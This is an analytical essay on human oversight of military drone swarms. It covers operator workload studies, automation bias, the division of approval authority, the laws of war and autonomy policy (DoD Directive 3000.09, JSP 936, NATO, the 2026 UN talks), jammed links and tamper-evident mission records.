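Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and the exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct dozens of real robots using ready-made tactics. But they measured only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system. Rain moved four of the 12 shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. On the main days with one swarm commander, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, so the totals above 100 include simulated ones. The largest group of real vehicles, 140 in all, had two swarm commanders.

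The exercise hardly tested anyone's ability to judge findings. Printed square codes, called AprilTags, stood in for bombs, hostile fighters and civilians. When a camera read a code, the software looked up what it represented and put the matching symbol on the map, so nobody had to identify an object from an unclear image. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition errors, or having to interpret confidence scores, could increase the workload.

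Their measurements would have missed much of that increase anyway. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the software used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different task in which one person supervised one drone. Examining ambiguous pictures would mainly add visual work, which a fixed value couldn't reflect.

In earlier exercises, the team found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. This is another argument for sending a small cropped picture with each finding so that a person can check it.

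#### The second team's 174 robots

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator direct 174 real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator sketched areas and routes on a map, and software turned the sketches into tasks. In one example, nine tactics were enough to deploy every available robot.

However, this operator worked with a separate commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who monitored the robots and the network, and a field officer who ran the launches and recoveries with eight or nine assistants. Counting the whole team, there were about 14 robots per person. Taranta and colleagues explain that the roles reflect how much they found one person could handle without overload, so their staffing may be a better guide for an army than the ratio of 174 robots to one operator.

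They also provide less evidence about the operator than Adams and colleagues do. They didn't measure workload, and they write that a full user study would be worthwhile once more tactics are ready. The robots again read printed tags. The ground vehicles couldn't move precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the opening reconnaissance phase.

### Smaller groups and sudden changes

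Dstl has tested a much smaller combination on Salisbury Plain, where one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled one drone and two ground vehicles. Recognition software on board detected and classified threats for the operator. The Ministry of Defence's *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations* says the trial proved that crewed command vehicles can control such systems. It shows that the equipment worked together, but it gives no figures for workload, accuracy or the time the operator needed to check a threat, so we can't tell how well the operator coped.

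The number of drones can also change during a mission, when some fail or regain contact. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect operators' workload, using 34 people online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw groups of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two between clips, while 18 saw groups of 8 to 24 with larger changes.

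Changing the group's size by two barely affected accuracy, and changing it by four showed no clear pattern. When the group suddenly grew by eight or more, accuracy fell below that for a group that had been the same size throughout. After a small decrease, people rated the task as equally hard or harder than if the number had been constant, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. This effect disappeared with larger changes.

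An operator should therefore probably have drones join in pairs, where possible, rather than eight at once. But the experiment only weakly supports a specific limit, because the participants weren't trained operators, the samples were small, and a computer could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues also say that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems than on this kind of watching.

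*From One to Many* (2024) found that more active robots made a task seem harder and raised people's emotional arousal. Deactivating some robots could reduce both, which suggests that an overloaded operator could land two or three drones until the queue is shorter.

### How long the findings take to check

The median mission of UAV-SwarmAgent, the simulated search described earlier, produced 37 reported frames. At an assumed ten seconds per frame, a person would need about six minutes to check them all, which is as long as the mean flight with five drones in the same study. A burning house might take only three seconds to check, while a possible mine in long grass could take a minute.

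An operator who also directs the drones has less time to check the pictures. Suppose, as in the fan-out example, that each drone needs 15 seconds of attention after every 90 seconds without it, which takes up one seventh of the operator's time. The table shows how long after launch the operator finishes checking the last frame, using the study's formula for flight time and assuming that the number of frames stays at 37.

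| Drones | Flight time | Time left for checking during the flight | Operator does both jobs | Second person checks the frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 506 s | 434 s | 506 s | 506 s |
| 2 | 419 s | 299 s | 490 s | 419 s |
| 3 | 390 s | 223 s | 537 s | 390 s |
| 4 | 376 s | 161 s | 585 s | 376 s |
| 5 | 367 s | 105 s | 632 s | 370 s |

For an operator working alone, adding a third drone delays the checked findings, because it shortens the flight only slightly and leaves the operator less time to check the pictures. With five drones, the commander would wait about two minutes longer for checked findings than with one. A second person removes this delay. The drones in the simulation needed less attention than the calculation assumes, so the best number for a real unit could be higher than two, but a unit can easily repeat the calculation with its own times.

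Larger swarms could produce far more findings than one person can check. In one of Taranta and colleagues' runs, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If those had been real objects that each took ten seconds to check, keeping up would have required five people working without a pause.

Checking the reported frames also doesn't reveal objects that the recognition model missed, as it did in six of the UAV-SwarmAgent missions. Reviewing every picture isn't realistic, because five drones that each take one every two seconds produce about 900 in a six-minute flight, which would take two and a half hours to check at ten seconds each. A reviewer could instead look at every picture of the few places the plan depends on, such as the bridge, even if the model reported nothing there.

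### Automation bias

A person who checks 37 frames may still add little if they tend to agree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something false, such as a shadow labelled as a crater, which may cause an unnecessary detour. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the software raised no alarm, and an unreported mine can destroy a truck.

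Highly accurate software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The likely reason is that checking seems pointless after a long run of correct answers. If 99 of 100 findings are right, a reviewer who accepts everything is also right 99% of the time, so the reviewer and their commander may not notice that the checking has stopped.

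Few experiments have tested how soldiers respond to advice from algorithms. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target in a fictional military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This design shows when people abandon a correct answer because of bad advice and when they ignore good advice.

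The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its quality. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

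Timing is another possible explanation, because the public took part at least two years before the cadets, and many people became much more familiar with AI in between. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited), and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. An officer who has been awake for 20 hours and has a convoy waiting might trust the software more than a cadet at a desk would. The result gives some reason to think that training helps, but it doesn't show how much checking a tired reviewer would do.

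People can also trust software too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. So telling reviewers to distrust every finding would be a poor remedy. They need a way to tell which findings are likely to be wrong.

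### Ways to help the reviewer

A propose-and-confirm screen shows the operator a plan and waits for approval before the drones act. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for three simulated drones. A language model turns a spoken or drawn order into a plan. The operator sees a short summary and can open the model's written reasoning and the code for the drones. If the operator rejects the plan and gives a reason, the model must write a new plan that takes the reason into account.

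Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, tried four ways of controlling the drones in ten disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the new system cut task time by about 64% and raised the success rate by 7%. Operators rated their workload 43% lower.

Those are large gains, even for a sample of only ten people, but the new system also planned the mission for the operators, which probably explains much of the time saved. None of the three figures measures how often an operator caught a faulty plan. A lower workload could equally mean that the summary made checking easier or that people approved plans without reading them. Ji and colleagues' claim that confirmation completely mitigates the risk of language-model errors during execution is too strong, because an operator can confirm a bad plan.

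The table compares this screen with three other remedies. The last column covers only the drone studies in this section.

| Remedy | What it should improve | Main drawback | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-and-confirm screen | Gives the operator a chance to stop a bad plan | Approval can become a habit | Yes, with ten operators in simulation |
| Showing the evidence | Gives the reviewer grounds to disagree | Each decision takes longer | Only as part of that screen |
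| Grouping duplicates | Leaves fewer decisions | May merge two real objects | No |
| Second reviewer | Catches some of the first person's mistakes | Takes another person's time | No |

As with a movement plan, a reviewer should check a finding against evidence that is independent of the software's judgement, so a confidence score or a language model's written reasoning isn't enough. The reviewer would learn more from the original frame, the time and position error, an older picture of the same spot and a view from another angle. Whatever checks the law requires, a screen that shows only a red box and an "accept" button makes a real check almost impossible.

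It may also help to show reviewers each picture without its label first. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, people similarly gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A unit could also mix in pictures with known answers, including some that are mislabeled, to measure how often its reviewers accept a wrong label. Both ideas would need testing and would add to the review time.

Grouping duplicates saves the most time when several drones photograph the same thing. If the 37 frames show only 12 objects, and a person needs 15 seconds for each group, the review takes three minutes instead of six. The reviewer also sees several angles side by side. The software may wrongly merge two nearby craters, so the reviewer should be able to open each group and split it.

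A second reviewer catches more errors when they judge independently of the first. At the precision UAV-SwarmAgent achieved for wildfires, about 16 of the 37 frames are false alarms. If the first reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of those, about three get through. An independent second reviewer with the same error rate would cut that to 0.6 on average. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and follows it half the time, about 1.9 get through. The screen should therefore hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided.

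The closest thing to a test of two people sharing the work was OFFSET's last shift, when the two swarm commanders split the town between them. One said this lowered their workload, but the other said it raised it because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary. They didn't review each other's findings, so the shift provides little evidence about catching mistakes.

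A second reviewer can also do harm if either reviewer can delete a finding alone. If each independently rejects 10% of real mines by mistake, 19% of the mines would be deleted from the map. On a road, it is safer to keep any finding they disagree on and send a drone to look at it from another angle.

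## Who approves what, and who answers for it

An army can give three separate decisions to different people: whether a drone's picture shows a mine, whether the convoy should take another road, and whether anyone may attack the people who laid the mine. The commander can make some decisions before takeoff by setting limits on the area, time, height and permitted actions, but others depend on what happens during the flight.

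### Six decisions, from launch to attack

Suppose a commander has to send a supply convoy along a 6-kilometre road, and an operator has four unarmed drones to search it. The table shows one workable division of authority. Armies differ in the details, and a small unit may give several of these jobs to one person.

| Decision | Who can hold the authority | What the commander can set beforehand | What needs a live decision |
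|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Commander for the mission, operator for the moment of takeoff | Area, time window, heights, permitted actions | Weather, faults, other aircraft |
| Change of search area | Software inside the area, operator within an agreed margin, commander beyond it | Boundary and margin | Any search beyond the margin |
| Continuing without contact | Commander | Time limit, place to regain contact | Whether to hold the troops or send another drone |
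| Accepting a finding | Operator or a separate reviewer | Evidence required, expiry time | Whether the picture supports the label |
| Approving the movement plan | Commander | Alternative routes and when to use them | Departure, and anything the alternatives don't cover |
| Using a finding for an attack | A commander with authority to order that attack | Area, types of target, conditions for stopping | Whether this object is a lawful target now |

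The commander has to judge whether searching a road is worth revealing to an enemy that someone is interested in it. The operator knows whether a battery is weak or another aircraft is in the way, and should be able to refuse a takeoff without asking anyone. Countries that fly together also have to agree beforehand on which actions are permitted, as the three armies on Salisbury Plain did in 2026.

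Software can now make many changes to a search by itself. Airbus (2026) advertises a system in which the operator gives a simple order, such as to find every surface-to-air missile system in a defined area, and the software allocates the tasks and replans during the flight. This makes sense inside the approved area, because stopping four drones to ask which one should photograph a culvert would waste battery power. Sending a drone to a culvert 300 m outside the area is different, because another unit's troops or drones may be there. The commander could allow the operator to send drones up to 500 m outside the area on one side of the road, but not at all on the other.

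Dropping ground from the search also changes the search plan. If a drone fails and the software skips the last kilometre of a road to save the other drones' batteries, no drone crosses a boundary, but the commander may still believe the whole road is being searched. The software should report any ground it drops so that the commander can decide whether the rest is enough.

Nobody can direct a drone that has lost contact, so the commander has to choose its lost-link behaviour before takeoff. People on the ground can still hold the convoy, send another drone, or warn a neighbouring unit that a drone may be crossing its area for the next ten minutes.

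Whether a finding is good enough depends on its use. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a shape under a net beside a bridge is an enemy vehicle. Most commanders would take a 20-minute detour to avoid it. But attacking on this evidence alone would be reckless, because there is a 30% chance that the shape is something else, perhaps a farmer's truck. When reviewers accept a finding only for route planning, they should record that limit so that nobody later treats the finding as a confirmed target.

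A movement plan can include alternatives. A convoy leader ordered to take route A, or route B if anyone reports the bridge down, can switch without a radio call. This works only for the cases the staff thought of. If the bridge is intact but refugees are crossing it, the convoy leader has to reach the commander or decide alone.

A commander who hands a decision to software or a subordinate still answers for part of it. Suppose the commander lets a drone fly for up to 30 minutes without contact, and it flies for 50 and nearly hits a helicopter. If the operator entered the wrong limit, the operator answers for that. If the limit was entered correctly and the drone exceeded it, the supplier and whoever accepted the software into service have to explain why. In either case, the commander answers for judging 30 minutes acceptable in airspace that helicopters use.

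### When a finding feeds an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which seems to include reconnaissance. The duties for attacks are much stricter. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and refrain if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Britain and Sweden have ratified the protocol, but the United States has not.

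When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, and that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them. A drone group changes what is practicable, because if a second drone could look under the edge of a camouflage net within two minutes, a commander would find it hard to argue that another look wasn't feasible. Jamming may rule out the second look, but if there is still doubt whether a house or school is in military use, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it isn't.

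A Swedish demonstration in the winter of 2026 shows how little can separate a search from an attack. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a flight by a loitering munition, an armed drone that searches before it strikes. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the aircraft, and a start-up called Scaleout supplied the AI. People set the mission's parameters, which specified an armoured engineering vehicle, and pressed a button to start. The drone detected possible targets, worked out their positions and ranked the engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, with a pilot on standby.

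According to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. So people had chosen the kind of target before the flight, and the drone chose the individual vehicle. Until then, it had done the same work as any reconnaissance drone, and to attack it also needed only a ranking rule, an explosive and permission to continue.

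Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission took under 320. That left less than two minutes to reject the drone's choice, and a reviewer might need half that time for one difficult picture. The standby pilot was a safeguard only if the pilot could see which vehicle the drone had chosen and judge the choice in that time. The demonstration shows that the sequence can run on board, but the report gives no rate of wrong choices and mentions no jamming during the flight, so we can't tell from it how safe the sequence would be in a war.

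Ukraine says Russia already uses something similar. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this and other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They work for one side in the war, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, no person had a chance to carry out Article 57's duty to cancel the attack after the drone had picked its target. Only the drone could have stopped the attack, and only if it was able to detect a reason to.

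### Which rules cover an unarmed drone

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms, but excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a drone that only photographs a road. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

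Senior officials must also review most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. An engineer who adds an explosive and target-selection software to a reconnaissance drone would need approval at both stages, even if the recognition model stayed the same.

The rules are less clear when an unarmed drone passes its findings to an armed one. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people apply this definition only to the drone or munition, when the software that assigns the targets may make the real decision. It proposes that the definition cover that software too. This is persuasive for a group of drones that share one map, because a false finding does the same harm whichever drone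 carries the explosive. But CSIS would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include every route planner whose map someone later uses for an attack. Reviewers with too many systems to examine would probably examine each one less well.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may also change who is in charge. Its leaders are setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

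NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement describes present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but an officer can't tell from either which decisions count as critical.

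In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across defence. Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence* says this includes both robotic and purely digital systems, so the recognition model and the planning software used in a reconnaissance mission both fall under the policy. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists the policy's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

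JSP 936 also requires suitably qualified people who understand a system's behaviour and limits, according to *Principles into Practice*, a card from a military-ethics teaching set. For a drone unit, that could mean a reviewer who knows that the model's training data included no snow. Each major defence organisation now has a senior officer who oversees compliance, UK Defence Journal reports. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works because the policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, from the same teaching set. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines practical difficulties in applying the published part. The November 2024 version of JSP 936 still appears to be current.

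NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply whether or not a system is armed. Governability includes being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator can't switch off a drone that has lost contact, so the time limit set before takeoff has to stop it instead.

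### What states agreed at the UN in 2026

In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva finished three years of work on autonomous weapons. Its chairman later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, although the talks ran past midnight and most news reports give the 5th. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, confirms that the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text.

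The text affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and it includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also describes autonomous weapons. The expert group's provisional draft from December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described such a weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. A lone camera drone wouldn't fit that description, but if the final wording is similar, it might count as a component once software connects it to an armed drone and the two can complete an attack without a person.

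States also cut much of the text in the last hours. According to Human Rights Watch, they removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development and ethical considerations. Washington had sought flexibility on exercising human judgement, according to The Straits Times. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called the text substantially diluted. She still regarded its support for human control as the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026).

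In November, the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and under the convention's consensus rule one country can block a proposal. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. There is still no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons, so their use is governed by existing law such as Article 57.

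### Jammed links and the case for human judgement

Developers and officers who want more autonomy have practical reasons. Most drones depend on a continuous link to a person, and CSIS writes that most of them fall or drift off course when jamming or terrain cuts it. Remote control also occupies soldiers, because one attack by a single first-person-view drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to strike. The new US doctrine says that the speed of war and enemy AI may require "completely autonomous systems". CSIS also sees a risk in caution, because Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine.

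Companies that sell this autonomy make the same case. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises drones that choose targets on board without continuous radio links. But much of the argument is about navigating, avoiding obstacles and recognising objects, which a reconnaissance drone can do without radio contact and without hurting anyone. A unit could get most of the benefit for its searches and still require a person to approve any attack.

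The Red Cross wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Its president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for some of these restrictions in October 2023. TASS's *Главы ООН и МККК призвали начать переговоры по ограничению автономных систем оружия* lists limits on where, when and for how long such weapons operate, effective human supervision, and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

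So the Red Cross also wants limits set beforehand. The disagreement is over whether those limits are enough when nobody can intervene. Supporters of autonomy can fairly point out that a person deciding live may be looking at a blurred picture that is half a minute old, and may approve out of automation bias, while the drone has a fresh view from 50 m away. But the person may also know that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, which the drone's cameras can't show.

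### Can limits set beforehand replace a live decision?

A limit works only if someone foresaw the change, the drone can detect it, and the planned response is still safe.

| What changes | Can a limit deal with it? |
|---|---|
| The battery runs low | Yes, the drone measures it |
| The time limit passes | Yes, a clock is enough |
| The drone nears the boundary | Usually, but a false position can defeat it |
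| A friendly patrol enters the area | Only if the drone can recognise it or receive a warning |
| A suspected enemy truck turns out to be an ambulance | Only if the model can tell them apart from that angle |
| A ceasefire begins | Only if the order included its time |

Even the simple limits need a margin for error. Suppose a drone's position error across the boundary follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 m. If the drone turns back when its estimated position is 100 m inside, it will be over the line about 2% of the time. Spoofing can cause a much larger error, and the drone will have no indication that it needs a wider margin. The 2012 version of the US directive, as FAS quotes it, already listed jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

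How much a stale permission matters depends on what it allows. Assume that events which would make the commander withdraw it occur at a rate of 6% an hour. During ten minutes without contact, the chance of one is about 1%. For an unarmed drone, the usual result is a wasted flight or, at worst, a collision. Over 100 such flights, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-100 \times 0.01} \approx 63\%$$

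An army could accept that for photographs, but if the drones were armed, it would mean that at least one had probably been free to attack under a permission its commander would have withdrawn.

If the link is lost, a weapon with a human in the loop can't receive approval and doesn't attack, whereas one with a human on the loop can't receive an order to stop and goes ahead with the attack. An enemy who jams the link can therefore turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one, even if neither side intends it. If the designers want the weapon to be safe when contact is lost, they have to make its permission to attack expire at that point.

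If weapons had to call off an attack whenever they lost contact with their operators, an enemy could prevent every attack with a jammer. As a compromise, the 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact to attack only targets an authorised operator had already chosen. Such a weapon could still attack a tank chosen two minutes earlier, but the tank may since have stopped beside a bus. The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from the operator if it can't complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended.

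Limits work well for deciding when a drone should stop, but much worse for establishing that an attack is still justified, because that depends on facts that may have changed outside the drone's view. When unarmed drones are searching an area, stopping is nearly always acceptable, since the unsearched ground stays marked as unknown and someone can look again. A commander can therefore decide most of the search in advance. The case for deciding an attack in advance is weak, except perhaps where the target is very hard to misidentify and civilians can't enter the area.

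### What an investigator needs

After a convoy hits a mine or a drone attacks the wrong truck, an investigator has to find out what each person knew when they decided. That takes more than the drones' pictures. Suppose the records show these events:

- At 13:02 a drone photographs a hole in the bridge deck, and at 13:03 it loses contact.
- At 13:20 the commander approves the route over the bridge, relying on a picture from that morning.
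- At 13:40 the link returns and the new picture arrives. The operator opens it at 13:45.

The records of when the photograph arrived and was opened show that nobody could have seen it before the decision, although it was taken 18 minutes earlier. If the system kept only the time it was taken, the commander would appear to have ignored it. The investigator can instead ask whether the commander knew that the drone had stopped transmitting at the bridge. If the map still showed the bridge as clear, its designers share the blame. If the map showed it as unknown, the commander has to explain why the convoy left.

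A record of what was on the screen is therefore as important as the data behind it. An investigator who finds a warning like the analyst's note about the school in Minab still needs to know whether the people who approved the attack could have seen it. The investigator also needs the limits in force, the recognition model's version and confidence threshold, the software's original proposal, and every change a person made to it. For each approval or rejection, the system should save the person's name, the time and the evidence they opened.

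Losing contact makes the order of events harder to reconstruct. Tom's Hardware describes a second Scaleout test, for the Swedish Air Force, in which engineers weakened and then cut the connection to a computer in Uppsala. The computer kept recognising and logging objects, and sent the backlog when the link returned. It first sent signals showing that it was working, then critical alerts, and finally routine measurements. This order suits an operator in a hurry, but on a drone the routine measurements would probably include the positions needed to locate each finding, and they would be the first records lost if the link failed again.

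Scaleout says its platform records every version of a model, which would help an investigator find out why a drone recognised a truck one day and missed it the next. Since 8 September 2026, US rules have required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules don't require records of what a model reported during a mission or who accepted it. The UN text might have encouraged states to keep such records, but they removed its references to traceability, among others.

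A record is useful only if people can't quietly change it after an accident. One common protection gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry and $H$ is a function whose result changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. Changing the 13:20 approval would change every later fingerprint. Someone could still recalculate the whole chain, so another headquarters should hold copies of the latest fingerprint. The method can show that nobody has changed an entry since the copy was made, but not that the entry was true. If an operator clicked "accept" without looking, the record of that acceptance will still be intact, and only the record of which pictures they opened, and for how long, would suggest that they never checked.
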